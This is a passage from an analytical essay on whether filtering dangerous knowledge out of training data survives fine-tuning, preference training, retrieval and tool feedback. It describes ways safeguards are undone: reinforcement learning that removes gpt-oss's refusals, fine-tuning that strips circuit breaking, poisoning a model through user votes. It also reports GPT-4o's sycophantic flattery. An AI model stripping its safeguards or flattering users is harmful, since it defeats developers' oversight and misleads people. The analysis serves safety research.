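The functions of Yuan and colleagues illustrate both kinds. A model that knows func_2 and func_16 can derive func_2(func_16(x)), but what func_16 does is arbitrary. If a model knew all 25 functions but not which name belonged to which, reasoning alone could not narrow down the 25! possible assignments, which number about 1.6 × 10^25 (about 84 bits).

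Reasoning can't recover arbitrary facts like these names, but search could if the scorer scored each name separately. The searcher would need at most 24 guesses for the first name, 23 for the second and so on, or 300 in total. If the scorer gave credit only when the entire list was right, the search would take about 8 × 10^24 guesses on average.

The experiment with invented biographies points to the same division. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the parts-first model's errors came from facts in the prompt. Afterward, 70% of the remaining errors came from facts it was supposed to remember, usually at the last step. Training had greatly improved how the model connected facts, leaving memory as its main weakness. A filtered model would lack some of the facts it needed to remember.

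Much scientific knowledge falls between the two kinds. For example, the laws of physics determine a material's melting point, but measuring it may be easier than calculating it. A practical skill usually combines a general method with many such details. Filtering therefore probably gives more lasting protection against skills that depend on measured details than against skills that are mostly method.

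### Could a capable model work it out again?

Critics of *Deep Ignorance*, the study by O'Brien and colleagues, have argued that a capable model could re-derive knowledge that a filter removed. The model would still know general chemistry and biology, and people first discovered the dangerous knowledge without reading about it. A user could describe the desired result instead of naming the subject. On this view, a developer could prevent re-derivation only by also removing basic science or by weakening the model's reasoning, and either would make the model much less useful.

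The experiments on combining skills support part of this argument by showing that a model can learn to do things that were absent from its training data and that it had almost never done before. The parts are also hard to filter, because most have harmless uses.

The low test scores of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are weak evidence that models can't re-derive what filtering removed. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the test with hidden options gave them no opportunity to reason, so it measured what they remembered and gave little indication of what a model could work out in an hour.

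The strongest models of 2026 have settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, which suggests that they can handle long derivations. But mathematics is especially favorable for discovery because a proof follows from axioms the model already knows. As with AlphaEvolve's results, a program could check the answers, and nobody had filtered out the related mathematics. These discoveries are strong evidence that a model could re-derive a removed method, but much weaker evidence that it could re-derive the results of experiments it has never seen.

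The historical argument has a similar weakness. People did discover the knowledge without reading about it, but they had laboratories and years of failed experiments. Reasoning can help a model choose which experiments to run and reduce how many are necessary, but it can't supply the results.

Models trained only on old texts offer a natural test, because a cutoff date filters out everything learned later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's output describes a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. Nobody could have derived the actual events from pre-1931 texts, so these failures are not evidence about the model's ability to reason.

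Physics provides a fairer test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained first on pre-1900 texts and then, with reinforcement learning, on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. This looks like a small step toward re-deriving modern physics, although the prompts supplied the crucial observations, which had taken physicists years to obtain. The project's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* also says that the standard base model's 22 billion training tokens included some later text.

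Leakage is hard to avoid in such tests. The talkie team worried that later documents would get into the training text and that fine-tuning with modern language models would introduce modern knowledge. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the team acknowledging that feedback from modern models still influences how talkie behaves. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles. A convincing test of re-derivation would need a large model with a clean cutoff, a scorer whose feedback did not reveal the answer, and separate results for methods and facts.

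A model that can re-derive something may not be able to tell when it has done so correctly. If a derivation takes 30 steps and each is right 95% of the time, the whole derivation is right about 21% of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the correct derivations, but in a subject where checking requires an expert or an experiment, a searcher with neither would have several plausible derivations and no reliable way to choose between them.

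## Preference fine-tuning and user ratings

For many questions, no program can check the answer, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. This is called preference fine-tuning. Ordinary users take part when a developer trains on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

If a filtered model sometimes gives an answer, ratings can make that answer much more common. But each rating carries very little information, so ratings alone supply missing facts slowly. The knowledge can return much faster if a person or a stronger model writes the answers that people compare.

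### From comparisons to a training signal

In the standard method, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that the person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. A wins half the time if the rewards are equal, and 88% of the time if its reward is higher by 2.

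The developer then trains a second network, called a reward model, to estimate these rewards. Its loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Finally, reinforcement learning, sometimes in the group-based form described earlier, trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original.

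Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs, using the loss

−log σ(β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where w is the preferred (winning) answer and l the rejected (losing) one. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In their tests on summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning.

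### What ideal training does to a rare answer

Both methods aim at the same ideal model. To find it, define for each answer y

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term is the same for every π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q. The ideal model's probability for each answer is therefore the old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO uses the same equation for r(y). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the terms with Z and leaves the expression in DPO's loss.

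An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so suppose that a correct answer starts at 10^−9 and that all other answers share the same lower reward. The correct answer reaches a probability of 50% when its reward exceeds theirs by β · log(10^9), or about 21β. If it started at 10%, a difference of only 2.2β would be enough.

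An advantage of 21β may not require a strong preference. With β = 0.1, it is about 2.1, which means people would choose the correct answer over another one 89% of the time. In theory, then, a fairly ordinary preference can make a one-in-a-billion answer the usual one.

The formula requires a known reward for every possible answer, but people rate only the answers they see. If the model writes those answers, it needs about a billion attempts to produce this one. A reward model may correctly give a high score to an answer that wasn't in its training data, but reinforcement learning still has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it. The formula describes the result of perfect feedback and unlimited sampling, which aren't available to a search that starts from very rare answers.

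### Where the probability goes in practice

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. For example, if training with β = 0.1 makes the preferred answer 10 times less likely and the rejected answer 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

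Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers that people or other models had written. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of both answers, rephrasings of each and several other texts. The gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, as intended, but nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred one.

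Most of the lost probability went to the outputs the model was already most likely to produce, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. They measured it by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the earlier tokens of the preferred answer. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

A model computes a score for each possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step against one output lowers its score and raises the score of every other output in proportion to that output's current probability, so the most likely of the others gains most. The table shows one such step, of size 1, against the least likely of four outputs.

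| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 89% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The third output lost half its probability although nobody had rejected it. If it was the correct answer, the step made it harder to find. DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which offsets some of this, but in Ren and Sutherland's runs that push was usually too weak to make up for the loss.

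*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several other analyses in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred answers, but this drop is not inevitable. The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already very unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then applied DPO. Other answers lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose this model's answers over a normally trained model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 chose them 60% of the time.

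These experiments used general conversation, so they don't directly show what would happen on a subject removed from the training data. But a filtered model's most likely answer to a question on that subject is probably plausible but wrong. If squeezing works the same way there, DPO could make the model more confident in that wrong answer, even when the training pairs contain the correct one.

### How much a rating can teach

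Each kind of feedback can carry only a limited amount of information. Choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits.

| Feedback | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Choice of the best of 16 answers | 4 bits |
| 1,024 tokens of written comments | About 17,600 bits |

The last figure comes from *LLM-as-a-Coach* by Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), who assume a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. They warn that it measures the capacity of the text, and that the useful information may be far smaller. Their results support the warning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on feedback from a frozen copy of itself, given either as scores or as written advice. The model's performance on new prompts rose from 78.1 to 79.2 with scores and to 80.0 with advice. Advice had 5,000 times the capacity of scores but added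 only 0.8 points more, perhaps partly because a copy of a model has no knowledge that the model lacks.

Written comments can still help where scores are useless. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one model to point out the first wrong step in another's solution, which led to progress on problems where every attempt had failed. On a filtered subject, though, such a critic would bring in outside knowledge, much as someone who writes a dense reward does.

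A real rating that compares two answers usually conveys less than the maximum of one bit. If the outcome is 90% predictable, the comparison conveys at most 0.47 bits, and a rater who picks the wrong answer 20% of the time conveys at most 0.28 bits per comparison. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users who differed in how carefully they compared answers. Dropping the least attentive fifth before training raised the average reward by more than 10%, although it left less data.

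Suppose a filter has removed 1,000 arbitrary facts, each with 1,024 equally plausible values. Each fact takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the whole set takes 10,000 bits. Recovering them all requires at least 10,000 perfect comparisons, or about 36,000 from raters who are wrong 20% of the time. At 20 tokens each, the facts would fill 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

The estimate of 10,000 comparisons is optimistic because it assumes that each one rules out half the remaining values. That is possible for dates, where a rater can say which of two guesses is closer. For names, two wrong guesses are usually equally wrong, so choosing between them provides no information. A rater who could only mark complete guesses right or wrong would need about 512 guesses per fact on average, or 512,000 in total.

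A reward model doesn't get around this limit. It can score millions of new answers after training on a few thousand comparisons, but its information comes only from those comparisons and its earlier training. Developers often build the reward model from the language model itself. If that model was trained on filtered data, n comparisons can add at most n bits about the missing facts. A reward model built from an unfiltered model could add more, as an unfiltered judge model can.

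A large service can collect enough ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025. If one in a thousand had voted once a week, their votes could have carried up to 500,000 bits a week, or 50 times what the example needs. But votes convey a missing fact only if they depend on it. Users who don't know the fact and can't test the answer will mostly vote based on something else, such as tone or length.

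### Why a few bits can release a suppressed ability

A few bits of feedback can be enough when the knowledge is already in the weights. If a model can either refuse a chess question or answer it well, choosing between those two behaviors takes one bit, however much chess the model knows. The rating only has to select the behavior that uses the knowledge, not describe the knowledge itself. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats bits as a means to reward rather than an end, so their value depends on what the learner can do with them.

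In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model at random and replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Neither the questions nor the rewards could teach the model any arithmetic, but its accuracy on new arithmetic problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

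The researchers had to measure accuracy to find the best of 32 runs, and that selection adds at most five bits of information. A typical run also gains much less than the best one. In a related experiment with real questions, 16 runs with random rewards raised accuracy by 13.7 points on average, while the best run raised it by 43.5. The 32-run result is still strong evidence that the model already had most of the ability.

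In the same project, copies of the model from early in pretraining, which lacked the ability, barely improved even when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same accurate rewards. A filtered model and an unlearned one might likewise start with the same low score and respond very differently to the same ratings.

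### Who writes the answers

How much a model can learn from a preference pair depends mainly on where the answers come from. In the basic version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the original model writes both answers and a person only marks which is better. The model could already produce both answers, so the only new information is the label, which is at most one bit. Training on such pairs can bring out a hidden ability. It can also help build a new one if the model sometimes combines its skills correctly and the rater notices.

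When a person or a stronger model writes the preferred answers, all of their text comes from outside the model being trained. Training on them is therefore importing, even if the developer describes it as learning from preferences. The labels on 1,000 pairs carry at most 1,000 bits, but at 200 tokens each, the preferred answers contain 200,000 tokens. That is about twice as much text as Glarou and Jaggi needed to restore their filtered model's prediction of medical papers.

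With answers from outside the model, training also doesn't have to wait for a first success, because DPO can raise the probability of an answer that the model would never have written. The squeezing effect works against this, but an easy way around it is to fine-tune on the preferred answers before starting DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the pairs come from another model. That first step trains the model on the missing text without using the ratings.

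*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that DPO on fixed pairs behaves much like ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When the pairs come from outside the model being trained, the earlier experiments that fine-tuned filtered models on the removed subject are therefore a better guide than the one-bit limit to how much capability could return. Developers use such pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of smaller models that learn from preference data generated by larger commercial systems. If the larger system was trained without the filter, its pairs could restore some of what filtering removed from the smaller model.

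*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could teach a model new false claims using only prompts and votes. The model wrote the answers, but the user prompted it so that some of them contained the claims, then voted for those answers. After training, the model repeated the claims to other users.

Hillel and colleagues correctly conclude that preference training can change a model's knowledge as well as its style, so a developer who trains on user ratings could let filtered material back in. But the user in their experiment knew in advance which claims to reward. Someone who lacks the removed knowledge couldn't use votes this way to discover it.

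### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

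User preferences also helped the update pass its tests. The small group of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users. It was judging the model partly by the kind of feedback used to train it, which made the sycophancy harder to see.

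In this episode, ratings helped bring back a behavior that a developer had tried to suppress, but the behavior was a propensity. Flattery requires no rare facts, and OpenAI's account implies that GPT-4o already had the tendency while other training restrained it. Under the reweighting formula, flattering answers were common enough to need only a small reward advantage, whereas a correct answer that starts at one in a billion would need a much larger one. The episode is therefore a warning about safeguards that depend on training a model to behave well, but it provides little evidence about whether ratings could restore knowledge that a model never had.

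It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change.

A similar preference for pleasing answers on a filtered subject could work against the searcher by training the model to sound more expert without making it more expert.

### Preference training on filtered models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether preference training can restore a capability that data filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with prompts, further training on text and changes to internal activity, but did not train them on ratings.

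The closest test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). To see whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly, they filtered discussion of AI out of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They evaluated models on scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one. Before any fine-tuning, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

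The team then gave all its models the same fine-tuning, including DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. This reduced the differences that pretraining had created but did not remove them. A model whose pretraining had included extra stories about well-behaved AI showed the clearest remaining difference. When prompted to behave well, it chose the bad action 9% of the time after DPO, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

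So the effects of pretraining data can survive a fairly large amount of preference training. But Tice and colleagues measured a propensity rather than a capability, and they did not choose their preference pairs to restore what the filter had removed, as someone trying to undo a filter would.

Rathi and Radford also trained filtered models, after pretraining, to refuse medical questions. Models whose pretraining data had individual medical tokens filtered out learned this as well as the unfiltered model or better, while a model whose data had whole documents filtered out learned it poorly. This again shows how filtering affects later training in behavior, but it doesn't test whether the medical knowledge could return.

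The twin comparison proposed for the other kinds of search would also work here. Each model would be trained on two sets of pairs, one it wrote itself and one an expert wrote. Fine-tuning on only the preferred answers from the expert's pairs would show how much of any recovery came from the text and how much from the ratings.

The self-written pairs would also help detect leakage. Suppose that after 2,000 comparisons the filtered model could state all 1,000 facts from the earlier example, which amount to 10,000 bits. If neither the prompts nor the reward model contained the facts, the ratings could have supplied at most 2,000 bits. At least 8,000 bits must already have been in the model, either because the filter missed them or because the facts were less arbitrary than they seemed.

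## Information from outside: retrieval, tools and real-world tests

Text filtered out of a model's training data usually remains at its original source. Most pretraining text comes from the web, so a model with a search engine may find much of what was removed. Running programs or experiments can also reveal facts that the training data lacked.

Data filtering does little to stop a model from using facts that someone can look up and put in its prompt. It should do more against knowledge that a searcher can get only from slow, unreliable experiments. Researchers have tested the first claim directly, but the second rests mostly on reasoning.

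### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

To test whether filtered models could use the removed biology when given it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the collection used to build their filter. Experts were meant to know the answers without the abstracts, while nonexperts were meant to find the questions hard without them and very easy with them. The researchers tested the models both "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the matching abstract in the prompt.

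The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best results may require knowledge in the weights as well as in the prompt.

The test was easier than a real search. The prompt always included the right abstract and no misleading or conflicting text, whereas a real searcher has to know what to look for and which sources to trust. The questions also required little more than careful reading. A task that combines details from twenty papers would depend more on background knowledge, and this experiment gives little indication of how well a filtered model would do on it.

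O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with a search engine could often read the material without a model's help. That is true for these questions, which a nonexpert should be able to answer from the abstract. A model would help more if the documents were too technical for the person to follow or too numerous to read.

Retrieval matters for feedback-driven search mainly because it can make the first success much more likely. Suppose a filtered model answers a question correctly from memory once in a million attempts, but half the time with the right page in its prompt. If it finds that page in one attempt out of 100, its overall success rate is about 1 in 200. In reinforcement learning with groups of 16 answers, about 8% of groups would contain a correct answer, compared with one in 62,500 without retrieval. Training could reinforce those successes, but it would be importing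 the missing fact from the page.

The same weakness can be useful to a developer that keeps its model's weights private. Much biology has both harmful and harmless uses, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive documents in a separate database that the model can search only in trusted users' sessions. Other users would get a model that was not trained on those documents and cannot search them.

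### Circuit breaking as a second layer

Filtering removes knowledge but leaves the model able to read about the subject. Circuit breaking, the safeguard that fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid, interferes with that ability. If h is the model's internal activity on a text before the training and h′ is its activity afterward, the training pushes h′ toward a right angle with h (h · h′ = 0) when the text is harmful and keeps h′ close to h when it is harmless. On harmful text, later layers then no longer receive the pattern they would normally use.

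In a variant with latent adversarial training, the developer also disturbs the model's internal activity to try to bring out the unwanted answers, and trains the safeguard to work despite this. EleutherAI's web page for the unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for both versions. The biology columns show WMDP-Bio scores with the answer options visible and hidden, and the last column shows the average on four general tests.

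| Model | Biology, options visible | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, adversarial version | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Strict filter, adversarial version | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

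With the adversarial version, the unfiltered model scored about as low as the filtered one, although its knowledge of biology was only suppressed.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking was more useful on the open-book test. Filtered models with either version of circuit breaking mostly failed to answer the biology questions, even when the abstract in the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking also helped against an attack that put 16 worked examples of biology questions in the prompt, which had raised the scores of models with filtering alone.

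However, none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. This makes sense, because the abstract supplied the biology and the fine-tuning only had to undo circuit breaking. On an unfiltered model, fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology was enough to undo it. If the same is true of a model with both data filtering and circuit breaking, an attacker who has the right document would not need to fine-tune on a collection of biology papers.

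The value of circuit breaking as a second layer therefore depends on who has the weights. A user of a hosted model can supply documents but usually can't remove circuit breaking, so the two safeguards compensate for each other's weaknesses. Someone with the weights can remove it and then supply the documents, so against them filtering mainly protects knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

### Training gpt-oss with a web browser

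OpenAI has tested how far an attacker could improve a model trained on filtered data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, as capable as possible in biology and computer security before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

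According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

The team used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to answer questions with a web browser, using public and internal datasets. Some of these datasets required more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

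The trained model scored substantially higher than the released model on many biology tests. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained model exceeded the estimated expert score of 20%. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data for that skill.

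Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Removing refusals revealed knowledge that the model already had, while browsing added information from the web. The study therefore provides little evidence that reinforcement learning rebuilt knowledge that the filter had removed. Using more compute at test time, by taking the most common of several independent answers, did not improve accuracy on the one biology test for which the team reports trying this.

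The trained gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On external tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. The other open models had received no comparable training, so the results probably understate what an attacker could do with them.

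### Why gpt-oss is a weak test of filtering

Wallace and colleagues tested whether filtering had reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by comparing it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the biology data had apparently made little difference.

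This is unsurprising if the remaining half covered most of the same facts. In the experiments with school word problems, 1% exposure was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The two OpenAI models also differed in more than their data, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology. If so, this is probably because the model had already learned most of what it could from such text. A more thoroughly filtered model would have more to gain. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the filtered documents, which they acknowledge might improve the model further.

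The study is therefore good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with this model in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that filtering can withstand reinforcement learning with a browser, because the filter may have removed too little to make a difference.

### What others have published since

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent and part of the sixth. The sixth asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model able to add significantly to existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI concluded that the trained model stayed below that level but has not published its thresholds, so outsiders can't check how close it came.

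The review was also limited in scope. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, and considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It was not asked about an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

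The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes users can make, such as merging models or training one model on another's answers.

The comparison with o3 is now badly out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged every model they evaluated to be well below the "High" level in computer security. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold in that field. Open-weight models have improved too. Without hints, every model in the gpt-oss study scored zero on simulated computer networks. NIST, the US standards agency, has since reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in another simulated network, compared with 28.5 for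 the most capable US models. The tests differ, but a 2025 finding that an open-weight model lacks a security skill is weak evidence that newer ones lack it.

### How a test can teach

Search with a scorer can also add knowledge that nobody has written down, because a real-world test can supply facts that don't follow from the data left after filtering.

Software is an unusually good source of outside information. Suppose a filter has removed every text about a harmless charting program, and the model has to write code that uses the program. If the model guesses the wrong name for a command, the computer may return an error message within a second, giving the faulty line, the unknown name and sometimes the correct one. That message can carry far more information than a pass-or-fail score, which carries only one bit. The program's help text and source code may contain much of the rest, so a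 searcher who has the program already has much of the knowledge that the filter removed.

Suppose the filter has removed everything about baking sourdough bread. Each loaf takes about a day. If it comes out dense, the cause could be weak starter, a cold kitchen, the wrong flour or too little time, and you can't tell which from the loaf. Repeating the recipe may give a different result. Laboratory experiments have the same problems, and often need expensive equipment, scarce materials and practical skill.

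A rough calculation shows how much the speed of testing matters. Greenblatt and colleagues scored 32,000 answers in one of their attempts to recover a hidden ability. At one second per test, a single computer could score that many in under nine hours. If each test were a three-day experiment, a laboratory running ten at once would need about 26 years.

Noise increases the number of experiments needed. If a pass-or-fail experiment gives the wrong result 30% of the time, each result carries at most 0.12 bits of information, so it takes more than eight of them to match one perfectly reliable result.

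The three days, ten experiments and 30% are assumptions, and real laboratories vary widely. Some run hundreds of samples at once, and many instruments return detailed measurements rather than a single pass-or-fail result. A computer simulation could also replace slow experiments with fast ones, but only if it is accurate about the details that the filter removed. Someone has to build the simulation from existing knowledge and measurements, so a searcher who uses one is bringing in that knowledge from outside.

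### How far the evidence supports the comparison

If software feedback is much easier to get and more detailed, search should weaken a filter on software skills more than one on laboratory knowledge. There is some direct support for the software half of this argument. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of recorded security sessions, reports that such sessions already produce automatic signs of success that can serve as rewards, such as exit codes, the numbers a program returns to show whether it finished properly.

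Researchers also use this kind of feedback to improve their systems. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a tool in which several agents test web services for faults and learn from the services' replies which requests to try next. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that a seven-person team improved open-weight models' programming and security skills by training them on examples the team had run to check. Other models supplied many of the examples, so the improvement came partly from importing those models' capabilities.

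Software feedback isn't always frequent or detailed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) points out that in long security operations, a meaningful result may come only after many preparatory steps, which makes it hard to tell which step helped. Such tasks have sparse rewards even though every command returns a reply within seconds.

Failed attempts can also draw attention to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. They think someone working on an isolated copy of a program could make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. They got the figure by extending a fitted curve, so it is approximate.

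Security training of gpt-oss provides the clearest evidence against expecting too much from easily obtained feedback. Training on 264 puzzles with answers that a program could check raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Browsing hardly helped either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. Fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions, or having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

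Most of the failures came from general problems, such as running out of time, misusing tools or giving up too soon. The model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to learn from another 264 puzzles. OpenAI describes its filter as aimed mainly at hazardous biology, so the puzzles probably didn't test a skill that filtering had removed. The result shows that fast, automatic scoring doesn't guarantee progress, but it doesn't show how the same training would affect a model whose data had been filtered to remove software skills.

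The laboratory half of the argument has less support. The gpt-oss model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols after training with a browser, which suggests that some practical knowledge is hard to get from text. For one of the tests, scientists wrote down procedures they had used that weren't online, so the model couldn't just search for the answers. But none of these models learned from real experiments, so the study didn't measure how much laboratory feedback would cost or how quickly a model could learn from it.

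Researchers could measure part of the difference without hazardous material. They could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about an obscure programming language, then let both practice by running code in it. Some copies of each model would see full error messages, others would see only whether each program worked, and the rest would see those pass/fail results with 30% of them reversed. If the filtered model caught up quickly with full messages but hardly improved with the partly reversed results, that would be good evidence that feedback quality limits what search can restore. Researchers would still need to measure separately the time and money that real experiments require.

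The comparison already matters for open-weight releases. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive security abilities and planned to publish the model's weights. However a developer reduces such abilities, anyone with the weights can let the model practice on their own computers, where failed attempts have few consequences and the developer can't see them.

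## What a safety case based on data filtering has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer that filters its training data would naturally base the case on inability, arguing that the model can't do the harmful task, so misuse adds little risk.

Filtering can support this argument fairly well for a hosted model if the developer also limits how often people can try to rebuild the removed capabilities. It provides much less support for an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a prominent recent example, falls far short of the standard.

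### The inability argument and its claims

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: inability (the model is too weak to cause serious harm), control (outside measures prevent the harm), trustworthiness (the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm), and deference (other AI systems have verified that it is safe). According to the paper, early safety cases will probably rely on inability, but developers will need the other arguments once models cross dangerous thresholds.

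Filtering is a way to keep using the inability argument for one subject while the model improves at everything else. The argument becomes harder to defend as the model improves, because a weak model fails at a dangerous task for many reasons, such as poor planning and frequent mistakes, while a strong filtered model may lack only the knowledge.

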